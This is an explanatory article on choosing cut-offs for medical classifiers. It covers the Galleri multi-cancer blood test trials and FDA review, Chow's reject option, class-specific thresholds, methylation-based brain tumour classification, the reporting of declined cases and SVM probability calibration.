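Suppose 100,000 people take a test and 1,000 of them have cancer. The table compares a high cut-off with a lower one, using invented but plausible sensitivities.

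| | 99.6% specificity, 40% sensitivity | 98% specificity, 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 400 | 600 |
| Cancers missed | 600 | 400 |
| False alarms | 396 | 1,980 |
| Share of signals that are cancer | 50% | 23% |

The lower cut-off finds 200 more cancers and reduces specificity by only 1.6 percentage points. Across 99,000 people, though, that reduction adds 1,584 false alarms, which makes the total five times as high and amounts to about eight more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

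Liu argues for the high cut-off because pooling more than 50 cancers raises the combined prevalence, so a test with moderate sensitivity can still find many cancers while most people told of a signal have good reason to worry. Tests with lower specificity have done worse. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* reports that a rival test, CancerSEEK, had a specificity of 98.9% in about 10,000 women, and only 19.4% of its signals were cancer. *The Terminator* reports that in the first PATHFINDER study of Galleri, with a specificity of 99.1%, 35 of the 92 people with a signal had cancer. The tests and the people differed, so the cut-off explains only part of the gap.

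Eight false alarms per extra cancer isn't obviously too many. Surgeons who use ADNEX at its usual threshold accept nine. For people with symptoms, England's National Health Service (NHS) accepts about 16 clear investigations for each cancer found, since 6% of its urgent referrals for suspected cancer end in a cancer diagnosis (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*).

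However, people with symptoms need an explanation whether or not they have cancer, while healthy people don't. A miss also does less harm in screening than in a clinic, because a mammogram or a later symptom may still reveal the tumour. The patient loses the benefit of finding it sooner, and quantifying that loss requires measuring how much the earlier diagnosis helps.

### From known cancers to a screening population

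GRAIL's main validation was a case-control study that compared blood from patients with newly diagnosed cancer and blood from people without cancer. *Early detection of multiple cancers* reports a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 51.5% overall and 16.8% at stage I. The patients already had a diagnosis, often presumably because a tumour had grown large enough to cause symptoms, so the test is likely to detect a smaller share of cancers in a screening programme.

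*Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PATHFINDER 2, which enrolled 35,878 people whose cancer status was unknown, all aged 50 or over, in the United States and Canada. The study tested each person once and followed them for a year, without a comparison group. Among the 32,007 people with complete follow-up, the test reported a signal in 287, of whom 173 had cancer and 114 did not. Another 267 people had a "no signal" result but were diagnosed with cancer within the year. Specificity was 99.64% and sensitivity was 39.3%.

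Nabavizadeh and colleagues caution against comparing this sensitivity directly with the case-control figure. A cancer that appeared ten months after the blood test counts as a miss, even if it was undetectable at the time. Sensitivity also depends on the mix of cancers. It was 54.9% without breast and prostate cancer, which the test often misses.

In the same study, 46.3% of people with a false alarm had an invasive procedure, such as a biopsy, in the first stage of follow-up. Four had surgery, which found benign growths. Half of the people with false alarms waited 70 days or more to learn that they didn't have cancer.

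### The NHS-Galleri trial

*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies with a randomised comparison. GRAIL paid for the trial and ran it with a British trials unit. The researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England once a year for up to three years. They tested the samples of a random half and stored the rest. Only people whose test found a signal learned their result, and the NHS then investigated them as urgent cases.

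Neal and colleagues give the test's results for each round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 70,325 | 64,498 | 62,323 |
| Cancers found | 419 | 261 | 257 |
| Cancers missed | 708 | 702 | 704 |
| False alarms | 303 | 257 | 304 |
| Sensitivity | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| Specificity | 99.56% | 99.60% | 99.50% |
| Share of signals that are cancer | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% |

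Specificity barely changed, but sensitivity fell by about a quarter after the first round, probably because that round had already found the cancers that were easiest to detect. A signal therefore no longer indicated the same probability of cancer. A programme that judged the test on its first year would have overestimated how well it performed later.

The false-alarm rate also rose with age, from 0.18% of people in their fifties to 0.76% of those in their seventies. The share of people in whom the test found a cancer rose just as steeply, so about half the signals in each group came from people with cancer.

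Across the three rounds, 3,051 people were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a test. The test named the right organ first for 815 of them (27%), put the wrong organ first for 122 (4%) and gave "no signal" to 2,114 (69%). Nearly all of the errors come from the first step, and the second step works well.

Some false positives may have detected cancer early. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer in the next two rounds, and for 44 of them the cancer was in an organ the test had indicated.

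The main question was whether testing would reduce diagnoses at stages III and IV, when cancer has spread, for 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. The researchers had projected a fall of about 20%. The tested group had 706 such diagnoses and the other had 688, a ratio of 1.03 with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14. That interval makes a fall of more than 8% unlikely.

The tested group had fewer stage IV diagnoses, 341 against 394, but more stage III diagnoses, 360 against 287. Sasieni and colleagues suggest that screening may have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. Their analysis plan did not allow a formal test of the stage IV result once the main test had failed, so it remains a hypothesis. The tested group also had more cancers diagnosed overall, 3,637 against 3,400. The researchers can't yet tell whether the extra cancers would have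 surfaced later or would never have caused harm.

### The FDA's two panels

People in the United States can already buy Galleri, usually for $700 or more, but approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could lead Medicare and private insurers to pay for it. In November 2023 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts how it should judge such tests. The questions, listed in the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Multi-Cancer Detection Tests* (2023), included whether developers should fix the specificity in advance to keep false alarms low, and what minimum specificity and sensitivity to require. Fixing the specificity in advance stops developers from choosing the cut-off that looks best after seeing the results.

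The agency also asked whether to calculate specificity for each cancer separately. That could be misleading for a two-step test. If only the healthy people wrongly told "pancreas" count as false positives for pancreatic cancer, every cancer can have a specificity close to 100%, even if the test gives many false alarms overall.

A second panel met on September 23, 2026 to consider GRAIL's application. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that all ten voting members agreed that the test is safe. They voted 6 to 4 that it is effective and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. According to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026), the panel objected to the phrase "early detection" because GRAIL had not shown that the test effectively detects cancer early. The Cancer Letter's *FDA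 advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) adds that the FDA will not consider clinical benefit in its decision. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. It expected to decide within a few months and does not appear to have done so yet.

GRAIL argues that the test picks up signs of more than 50 cancers, most of which have no screening test. It also states that the test found four to seven times more cancers than standard care alone, but that includes only cancers found by screening. In the NHS trial, these rose fourfold, from 290 to 1,173, while the total number of people diagnosed with cancer rose by only 7%, because doctors found most of the others in the usual way.

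The FDA's chief reviewer noted that the test had missed two of every three cancers diagnosed over the following year. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit group, warned that people with a negative result might put off seeing a doctor when symptoms start. They would have little reason to feel safe, since in the NHS trial "no signal" lowered a person's chance of a cancer diagnosis within a year only from about 1.5% to 1.1%. The trial can't show whether people would delay, because the researchers didn't tell participants about negative results.

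### Would a lower cut-off do better?

The NHS trial compared testing at one cut-off with no testing. Its main result is evidence against annual screening at that cut-off, at least over the first few years, but the trial did not try a lower one. The result would look the same if the cut-off was too high to find enough cancers in time or if finding them sooner makes little difference to their stage.

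The 2,114 missed cancers are an argument for lowering the threshold. Neal and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 0.98% to 19.9% for single-cancer screening tests, so a rate of 2% would not be unusual. But 55% of the missed cancers were prostate cancers, breast cancers or melanomas, and two thirds were at stage I or II when doctors found them. Finding those a few months sooner would probably prevent few late-stage diagnoses. Neal and colleagues want any gain in sensitivity to preserve the high specificity, and want researchers to check that the gain doesn't come from detecting harmless cancers.

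A lower cut-off with 98% specificity would have produced about 3,880 false alarms instead of 864 in the trial's 194,095 tests on people without cancer. To keep to eight false alarms per extra cancer found, it would have had to detect about 377 of the missed cancers, raising sensitivity from 31% to 43%. If GRAIL has kept the scores, it could check this without another trial by counting how many of the 2,114 people with missed cancers scored between the two cut-offs. Finding out whether those people would have lived longer would take a trial that acts on the lower cut-off.

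## The reject option: when a classifier should decline to answer

Galleri gives the same "no signal" result to a person whose score is just below the cut-off and to a person whose score is far below it. A classifier with a reject option can give "no signal" only to the person far below and leave the borderline person unlabelled, so that a doctor or a further test can settle the question. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when to reject in 1957, for machines that recognise characters, and returned to it in 1970.

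### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1, a correct label 0 and declining c. If P is the largest class probability, the most probable label is wrong with probability 1 − P. As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set out, the best policy is to decline when an answer would cost more than declining:

1 − P > c

P < 1 − c

Suppose declining to answer is c times as bad as making an error, and let P be the probability of the most likely label. If c is 0.2, one error is as bad as five declined patients, and the classifier should answer only when P is at least 0.8. With two labels, P is never below 0.5, so declining can be worthwhile only if c is below 0.5. With four labels, P can be as low as 0.25, so declining can be worthwhile for any c below 0.75.

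In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a classifier with calibrated probabilities gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99 for 600 patients, 0.85 for 250 and 0.60 for 150. The expected numbers of errors in these three subgroups are 6, 37.5 and 60. Coverage is the share of patients who get a label, and selective risk is the error rate among those patients.

| Patients who get a label | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
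|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 103.5 | 10.4% |
| All but the 0.60 group | 85% | 43.5 | 5.1% |
| Only the 0.99 group | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

Declining the 0.60 group avoids one error for every 2.5 patients declined. Also declining the 0.85 group avoids one error for every 6.7 additional patients. Under Chow's rule, the classifier therefore declines nobody if c is above 0.4, the first group if c is between 0.15 and 0.4, and both groups if c is between 0.01 and 0.15. The classifier would have labeled 90 of the 150 patients in the 0.60 group correctly, so avoiding 60 errors means giving 90 people a second look they didn't need.

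Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on the share of patients the rule can decline. Each declined patient had a probability of at least c of getting a wrong label, so the share declined cannot exceed the original error rate divided by c. With an error rate of 10.4% and c at 0.2, the limit is 52%. In the example, the rule declines 15% of patients.

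Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If the threshold is 0.8, it gives the same result whether a label's probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore replace the probabilities with one yes-or-no classifier per label, each trained to detect whether its label's probability is above 1 − c. If c is below 0.5, at most one label can pass. If none does, the program declines. This has the same structure as the default-class rule, except that the default is "declined" and "no disease" has to pass a threshold like any other label.

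### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Chow's rule in this form counts all errors as equal. Suppose instead that there is one disease with probability p, a miss costs Cm, a false alarm costs Cf, and declining costs d. The label "no disease" has an expected cost of p × Cm, so it is better than declining when:

p < d / Cm

Naming the disease has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf, so it is better than declining when:

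p > 1 − d / Cf

The classifier should decline when the probability of disease is between the two limits. If the loss is 20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for declining, the limits are 2.5% and 50%. For a patient with a 10% probability of disease, declining has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a disease label and 2 for sending the patient home.

Without a reject option, the threshold for the same costs is 1/21, or 4.8%. Most of the reject zone lies above that threshold, so the reject option mainly affects patients who would otherwise have received a disease label on weak evidence. The zone shrinks as d, the cost of declining, rises. It runs from 4.5% to 10% at d = 0.9 and disappears above d = 0.95.

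Doctors have long reasoned this way about tests. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer described two thresholds on the probability of disease for a doctor who can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. The doctor sends the patient home below the testing threshold, treats at once above the treatment threshold, and orders the test in between. If the test is always right and d is its cost, the testing threshold is exactly d/Cm and the treatment threshold is exactly 1 − d/Cf.

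Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for a test that makes mistakes. In the terms used here, with both rates belonging to the further test:

testing threshold = (false-alarm rate × Cf + d) / (false-alarm rate × Cf + sensitivity × Cm)

treatment threshold = (specificity × Cf − d) / (specificity × Cf + (1 − sensitivity) × Cm)

With the same costs and a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the thresholds are 3.3% and 13.8%. The upper threshold falls from 50% because the test would miss a tenth of the ill patients, and each miss costs 20. If a clinic sets d as if the next step were perfect, its classifier will therefore decline to answer for too many patients who have a substantial probability of disease.

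### Doubtful patients and unknown diseases

The default-class rule labels doubtful patients "no disease". It also gives that label to many patients whose disease is not among its labels, because none of its disease classifiers was trained to recognise that disease. The artery program, for example, has no label for an aneurysm. "No disease" is the only label that ends the investigation, so nobody is likely to notice the mistake until the patient comes back.

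Chow's rule handles doubt between known labels. It is much less reliable when a patient has a disease the classifier has no label for, because softmax probabilities always sum to one across the known labels. A logistic regression's predicted probabilities also move closer to 0 or 1 the further a patient's measurements are from the decision boundary, so the model can give a label a probability of 0.99 for measurements unlike any in its training data.

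Benso, Di Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Building gene expression profile classifiers with a simple and efficient rejection option*, separated the two cases. They worked with measurements of gene activity in 196 samples of seven blood cancers, and added three thresholds to ordinary multiclass classifiers:

1. If the highest class probability is below a lower limit, the program rejects the sample as fitting no known class.
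2. If it is above an upper limit, the program gives the sample that label.
3. If it is in between, the program gives the label only if the highest probability leads the second highest by a set margin.
4. If the lead is too small, the program reports "uncertain" when the second probability is also above the lower limit, and rejects the sample otherwise.

To set the thresholds without any real unknown cases, the researchers hid one known cancer at a time from the classifier and treated its samples as unknown. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the thresholds that best separated known from unknown samples.

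The best classifier was a random forest. When trained on six of the seven cancers, it accepted 77% of the samples from those six and rejected 63% of those from the seventh. Its accuracy at this task was 6 to 28 percentage points higher than that of methods that only learn a boundary around the known samples.

Those rates would still be hard to use in a clinic. If 5% of 1,000 samples came from an unknown cancer, the program would reject about 219 samples from known cancers and 32 from the unknown one. It would accept the other 18 samples from the unknown cancer as known. Only about one in eight rejected samples would come from the unknown cancer. The test also did not measure whether accepted samples got the right label.

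### A default class with a reject zone

A clinic can combine a default class, a reject zone and a check for unfamiliar cases in one algorithm. Let S be the total disease probability and M the largest single one, and suppose, as the default-class rule does, that naming the wrong disease costs a miss plus a false alarm:

1. Measure how far the patient lies from the training patients. If the distance is greater than for 99% of patients with known diagnoses, decline and report "unfamiliar".
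2. If S is at most d/Cm, answer "no disease".
3. If (1 − M) × Cf + (S − M) × Cm is at most d, name the most probable disease.
4. Otherwise decline, and report the labels still in contention.

The table shows both rules applied to five invented patients, again with a loss of 20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for declining. These losses give the default-class rule an override threshold of 4.8%.

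| Patient | No disease | Aorta | First iliac | Second iliac | Default-class rule | With reject zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | No disease | No disease |
| B | 0.940 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | No disease | Declined |
| C | 0.190 | 0.800 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Aorta | Aorta |
| D | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.050 | Aorta | Declined |
| E (unfamiliar measurements) | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | No disease | Declined |

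Patient B has a 6% chance of disease, spread over three arteries. Under the default-class rule, the patient goes home, with an expected loss of 1.2. The reject zone is based on the total probability of disease, so this patient falls inside it.

Patient D is almost certainly ill, but naming the aorta has an expected loss of 9.5 because the narrowing may well be in an iliac artery. If any disease label led to a scan of all three arteries, naming the wrong artery would add no loss, and the program should name the aorta.

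### When the probabilities are wrong

Using one threshold for all labels is best only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a classifier reports 0.90 for the aorta when the real probability is 0.75, and 0.75 for the first iliac when the real probability is 0.85. With c at 0.2, the threshold is 0.80, so the classifier labels the first patient, who has a 25% chance of a wrong label, and declines to label the second, whose chance is only 15%.

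Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassified and declined cases when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested them on multisensor remote-sensing images. In the example above, a higher threshold for the aorta and a lower one for the first iliac would reverse both decisions.

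Tuning class-specific thresholds requires enough cases of every class. Benso and colleagues avoided such thresholds because of the extra computation and complexity. The alternative is to recalibrate the probabilities, which would also let the clinic keep thresholds that follow from stated costs. Even with calibrated probabilities, different classes can still need different thresholds if the errors have different costs.

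### Missed disease behind a low error rate

Selective risk counts every error equally, so it can be low even when a classifier misses nearly all cases of a rare disease. Suppose a classifier tests 1,000 people, of whom 50 are ill, and declines to answer for 100. It correctly clears 880 healthy people and wrongly clears 20 ill ones. Its selective risk is 20 in 900, or 2.2%, even though the classifier was wrong about every ill person it gave an answer for.

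In *SCRIB*, Lin, Glass and colleagues found that a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one class. They studied programs that sort brain-wave recordings into five sleep stages, of which N1, the light sleep that follows wakefulness, is the hardest to recognise. N1 makes up about 5% of the recordings in one of their datasets, so a program could mislabel every N1 recording and still have an overall error rate near 5%. When they used a single confidence threshold to hold the overall selective risk (the error rate on recordings the program does not decline to classify) at 5%, the error rate for N1 was extremely high.

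A method published in 2022 sets a limit on the error rate of each class. Like class-conditional conformal prediction, it has a threshold for every label and returns all the labels that pass. The program answers if one label passes and declines if several do. The method uses held-out cases to search for the thresholds at which the program declines the fewest cases without exceeding any class's limit.

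The table shows how far, in percentage points, each class's error rate exceeded its limit, averaged over the classes. The limit was 15% for heart traces and 10% for the others.

| Data | One threshold for overall risk | Conformal method | Class-specific limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 46.2 | 21.6 | 0.9 |
| Sleep recordings (Sleep-EDF) | 16.9 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Sleep recordings (ISRUC) | 8.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
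| Chest X-rays | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the other two were designed to control different error rates. In the chest X-ray data, the COVID-19 class was too small to support a firm claim of "at most 5% missed". That claim takes at least 59 cases, and the researchers had only 34 COVID-19 images, half for setting thresholds and half for testing. Only cases the program answers count towards these limits, so a class it usually declines to classify needs even more cases.

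A limit on a class's error rate also doesn't guarantee that the program is useful to patients in that class. It could decline to classify 40 of 50 ill people, miss one of the other ten and still meet a limit of 10%. A developer should therefore report coverage for each class too.

The same experiments support Fumera and colleagues' point about imperfect probabilities. Lin and colleagues compared one threshold with several, using the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases declined (higher is better). One threshold did slightly better on simulated data with exact probabilities (90.1 against 89.9), but several thresholds did clearly better on the heart traces (82.6 against 77.0).

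### Brain tumours that match no class

Pathologists already use a reject rule when diagnosing brain tumours. Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, built a random forest that classifies samples by their DNA methylation pattern. It has 91 classes, nine of which are for non-tumour tissue. Using it in routine practice changed the diagnosis in up to 12% of cases.

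The program's calibrated scores for the 91 classes add up to 1. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* proposes requiring a score of at least 0.9 for a valid classification. By Chow's rule, this cut-off implies that assigning one tumour to the wrong class is as bad as declining to classify ten. *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool* reports a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 99.9% at this cut-off, and describes scores between 0.3 and 0.9 as indeterminate. Pathologists generally call a score below 0.3 "no match".

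A low score can mean that the tumour is of an unknown type, or that the sample contains little tumour and a lot of normal brain or inflammatory tissue. In the second case, a score below 0.9 may still point to the right class, which pathologists can check with other molecular tests.

Cut-offs other than 0.9 are also in use. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* reports 0.84 as the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Under Chow's rule, this cut-off treats one error as being as bad as about six declined tumours. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* applied 0.84 to a later version of the program with 184 classes, but acknowledges that nobody had fully investigated the best cut-off for that version. *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors* describes a Korean classifier that used 0.9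 and 0.5, and notes that "some cutoffs were initially chosen arbitrarily", although clinical use has since supported them.

A cut-off is also specific to one model. *Rapid DNA methylation-based classification of pediatric brain tumors from ultrasonic aspirate specimens* describes a neural network trained on the same reference tumours, whose best cut-off was 0.2. Of 19 children's tumours, 15 scored above it, and all 15 were classified correctly. The cut-off rejected the other four, of which two had the right class and two the wrong one. With only 15 cases, the true error rate above the cut-off could still be as high as 18%.

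Tran, Alom and Orr (2022), in *Comprehensive study of semi-supervised learning for DNA methylation-based supervised classification*, tested another model on the reference tumours. The model was based on support vector machines, and its raw scores were poor at separating right labels from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73. Calibration put the scores of different classes on a common scale and raised the area to 0.855.

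Tran and colleagues then used the Youden index to choose a cut-off of 0.8. It kept 79.5% of the right labels and 21.7% of the wrong ones, and 98.8% of the labels it kept were right. These figures imply that the classifier declines to label about 23% of tumours, and that its error rate falls from roughly 4% to 1.2% among those it still labels. About 85% of the declined tumours would have been labelled correctly.

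The main program has changed a lot since 2018. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes version 12.8, which was trained on 7,495 tumours and other samples and distinguishes 184 subclasses with 95% accuracy. By October 2024, users had analysed more than 160,000 samples on the program's website, and many fitted none of the 91 original classes. The researchers looked for clusters among the uploaded samples, confirmed them by other methods and found new tumour types, several of which the World Health Organization now recognises. Those samples would have been much harder to spot if the program had always named the most probable class.

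Version 12.8 also groups its subclasses into classes, families and superfamilies, so it can report a broader category instead of declining to answer. If two subclasses of one family score 0.48 and 0.45, neither reaches the 0.9 threshold, but the family scores 0.93. The pathologist gets a less specific answer, which may be enough to choose the treatment.

### Smears, slides and hospital records

A reject option helps more when a classifier's errors tend to get lower confidence than its correct answers. Albzour and Lam (2026, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*) compared a single neural network with an average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. They ranked the images from most to least confident and measured how far down the list each classifier got before its first error.

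| | Single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Total errors with every image labelled | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |
| Average calibration error | 2.5% | 3.4% |

The average of two networks was slightly worse calibrated, but its errors were concentrated among the images with the lowest confidence. Calibration matters if a clinic calculates its threshold from the relative harms of a wrong answer and a declined one. If the clinic sets the threshold from held-out cases, it only needs the classifier to rank patients well by confidence.

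A single confident mistake can change the coverage figures, and Albzour and Lam caution against treating the 72.8% as a validated threshold. When the classifier declines no images, the average of two networks is also the worse choice for anyone who considers a miss more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Nearly three quarters of the images show abnormal cells, whereas most images in a screening programme show only normal cells.

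Koziarski, Cyganek and colleagues (2021) used two thresholds to classify scans of prostate tissue in *DiagSet*. Their networks label thousands of small patches in each scan, and the program calculates the share of tissue patches that look cancerous. It answers "no cancer" if the share is at or below the lower threshold, "cancer" if it is at or above the upper one, and declines to answer in between. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds on 4,675 scans because they saw no clear way to decide how heavily to penalize an error or a declined scan.

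| Scans that get a label | Accuracy | Errors (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 98.59% | 93.92% | about 280 |
| 73.16% (thresholds 0.5% and 7%) | 99.04% | about 33 |
| 31.59% | 100% | 0 |

Moving from the first row to the second means declining about five more scans for each error avoided, and moving from the second to the third means declining about 59 more for each. A laboratory with enough pathologists might accept the first change, but the second would save so little reading that the program would hardly be worth running.

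These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Koziarski and colleagues measured accuracy on the same scans they used to compare the thresholds. The results also don't separate misses from false alarms. Misses are the more likely problem at the lower threshold, since a scan with very few cancerous patches can still contain cancer, whereas every scan with more than about 13% cancerous patches did.

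High accuracy can also apply to very few patients. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a program that assigns 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways using diagnosis and procedure codes. It was right for 34.8% of all stays, 86.4% of the 8% it was most confident about, and 93.0% of the top 3%. Its confidence ranked the cases correctly, but a hospital that accepted only the top 3% would still have to route the other 97% by hand.

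Doku also shows how declining to answer can make results worse. Accuracy among answered cases rises with the threshold only if, at every threshold, the predictions just above it are no more accurate on average than those further up. A program that predicted film ratings did not meet this condition when viewers' tastes changed over time, because its confidence depended on how many past ratings it had, which does not reflect a change in taste. Declining the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but declining 25% raised it to 1.035.

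Measuring confidence by the disagreement among five versions of the model worked better, with the error falling from 1.024 to 1.001. A diagnostic classifier could have the same problem if its confidence reflects how many similar patients it has seen and the disease has since changed. A developer can check by grouping recent cases by confidence and comparing the groups' accuracy.

### Counting the declined cases

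An accuracy study can make a classifier look better simply by leaving out the cases it declined. Suppose a classifier tests 1,000 people with the following results:

| | Disease label | "No disease" | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 36 | 2 | 12 | 50 |
| Healthy | 38 | 722 | 190 | 950 |

The sensitivity and specificity depend on what happens to the last column:

| Treatment of declined cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
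|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Counted as disease labels | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| Counted as "no disease" | 72.0% | 96.0% |

The first row describes only the 798 people who got an answer. The FDA's 2007 guidance on studies of diagnostic tests warns that discarding equivocal results, which are neither positive nor negative, will probably bias the estimates. It suggests reporting two sets of figures, one counting equivocal results as positive and one counting them as negative, as in the second and third rows.

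Which of the two rows is closer to the truth depends on who receives the declined cases and what they do next. If every declined patient has a further test, the second row is correct, and the clinic should plan for 276 follow-up tests rather than 74. If declined patients tend to go home without one, the third row is more accurate.

The STARD checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies requires authors to explain how they handled indeterminate results and to state whether they chose their cut-offs in advance or after exploring the data. Both requirements matter for a reject option, because a developer who can move the cut-offs after seeing the results can reach almost any selective risk by declining enough patients.

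*Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool*, a study of brain tumours in 182 children, reports that version 12.8 of the methylation classifier assigned 82.8% of the tumours (135 of 163) to a family with a score of at least 0.9. This calculation excludes 19 samples that the program classified as control tissue. All 19 came from children with a tumour, so for a doctor who wants to know how often the program will identify one, the relevant figure is 135 of 182, or 74.2%.

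## Why support vector machines fit these rules badly

Jones and colleagues used the default-class rule only with logistic regression. They wrote that building the rule with a non-probabilistic method such as a support vector machine (SVM) is "not possible", although an SVM had outperformed logistic regression at finding narrowings in the aorta. The rule finds the most probable disease, then compares its probability with the override threshold, t. Raw SVM scores are unsuitable for both steps, but developers can convert the scores to probabilities or train SVMs that don't need probabilities.

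### What an SVM score measures

A basic SVM computes its decision score in the same way as logistic regression, but training penalises mistakes differently. Let y be +1 for a training patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it. The penalty for that patient is the hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

An ill patient with a score of 1.4 adds no loss, one with a score of 0.3 adds 0.7, and one with a score of −0.5 adds 1.5. Training finds the weights that minimise:

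½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of hinge losses)

A patient with a score of zero lies on the boundary, and scores of −1 and +1 mark the edges of the margin, the strip on either side of the boundary. Smaller weights make the strip wider. The constant C sets how heavily training penalises patients inside the strip or on the wrong side of it. A patient beyond the correct edge adds no loss, so moving that patient's score further out doesn't reduce the loss.

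To see how the score relates to probability, take a large group of patients with identical measurements, of whom a share p are ill. They all get the same score, z. If z is between −1 and 1, their average loss is:

p × (1 − z) + (1 − p) × (1 + z) = 1 + (1 − 2p) × z

The loss is lowest at z = −1 if p is below 0.5 and at z = +1 if p is above 0.5. The table compares these ideal scores with those for the logistic loss, which logistic regression uses, and the squared hinge loss.

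| Share ill | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Squared hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −2.20 | −0.8 |
| 0.4 | −1 | −0.41 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | +1 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | +1 | 2.20 | 0.8 |

With the hinge loss, the ideal score depends only on whether the probability of disease is above or below one half. A clinic that names a disease when its probability reaches 30% needs to separate a patient at 10% from one at 40%, but the ideal SVM gives both the same score. If a disease is so rare that its probability stays below one half whatever the measurements, the ideal SVM gives every patient −1.

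Real SVMs don't reach this ideal, because they are trained on a limited number of patients and the penalty on large weights keeps their scores from jumping straight from −1 to +1. The scores therefore vary smoothly and often rank patients well. But nothing in the training ties a given score to a given probability, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues list the hinge loss among the losses that cannot be used to estimate probabilities.

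The squared hinge loss does allow probabilities to be recovered from scores. Its ideal score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the class, so a threshold of 10% corresponds to a score of −0.8. The fast linear SVM in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses this loss, according to the manual's *Support Vector Machines* section. A developer could in principle apply a default-class rule directly to its scores, but the scores match the probabilities only as well as the model fits, so the match still needs checking on held-out patients.

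### Scores without a common scale

Scores from separate SVMs don't share a scale, because a score of 1 marks the edge of the margin and each SVM sets its own margin. Suppose that held-out patients show the following relationships for two of the arteries:

P(aorta) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

P(first iliac) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × score))

A support vector machine scores a patient 0.8 for the aorta and 0.5 for the first iliac, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.69 and 0.82. With a threshold t of 0.75, the default-class rule should select the first iliac. No single cut-off on the raw scores gives that answer, because a cut-off of 0.8 or lower selects the aorta and a higher one selects no disease.

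The two probabilities add up to 1.51, which is impossible for a patient who can have only one narrowing. Each formula can still be right on average. Among all patients who score 0.8 for the aorta, 69% may have a narrowed aorta, but few of them will also score 0.5 for the first iliac. For a patient with two high scores, the program has to calculate the probabilities from both scores together.

One-versus-one classification avoids comparing scores by counting votes, but the counts are too coarse for a threshold. Four labels require six pairwise classifiers, and each label takes part in three, so it gets between zero and three votes. A label can win outright only with all three votes, because if it has two, the other three labels share the remaining four and at least one of them also has two or more.

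Ties can therefore occur. According to the manual page for *SVC*, scikit-learn's standard SVM, the program by default chooses whichever tied label comes first in its list. Whether a patient with tied votes is labeled "no disease" can thus depend on the order in which the developer listed the labels.

### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed the usual repair in 1999. It fits a logistic curve, like the two above, that converts scores to probabilities:

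P(disease) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

The developer estimates a and b as follows:

1. Divide the training patients into five groups.
2. Train an SVM on four groups and use it to score the fifth. Repeat until every patient has a score from an SVM that did not train on them.
3. Fit the curve to these scores and the patients' diagnoses.
4. Train a final SVM on everyone and convert its scores with the curve.

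Step 2 is necessary because training pushes the training patients' scores towards the correct side of the decision boundary, so a curve fitted to those scores would make the SVM look more reliable than it is.

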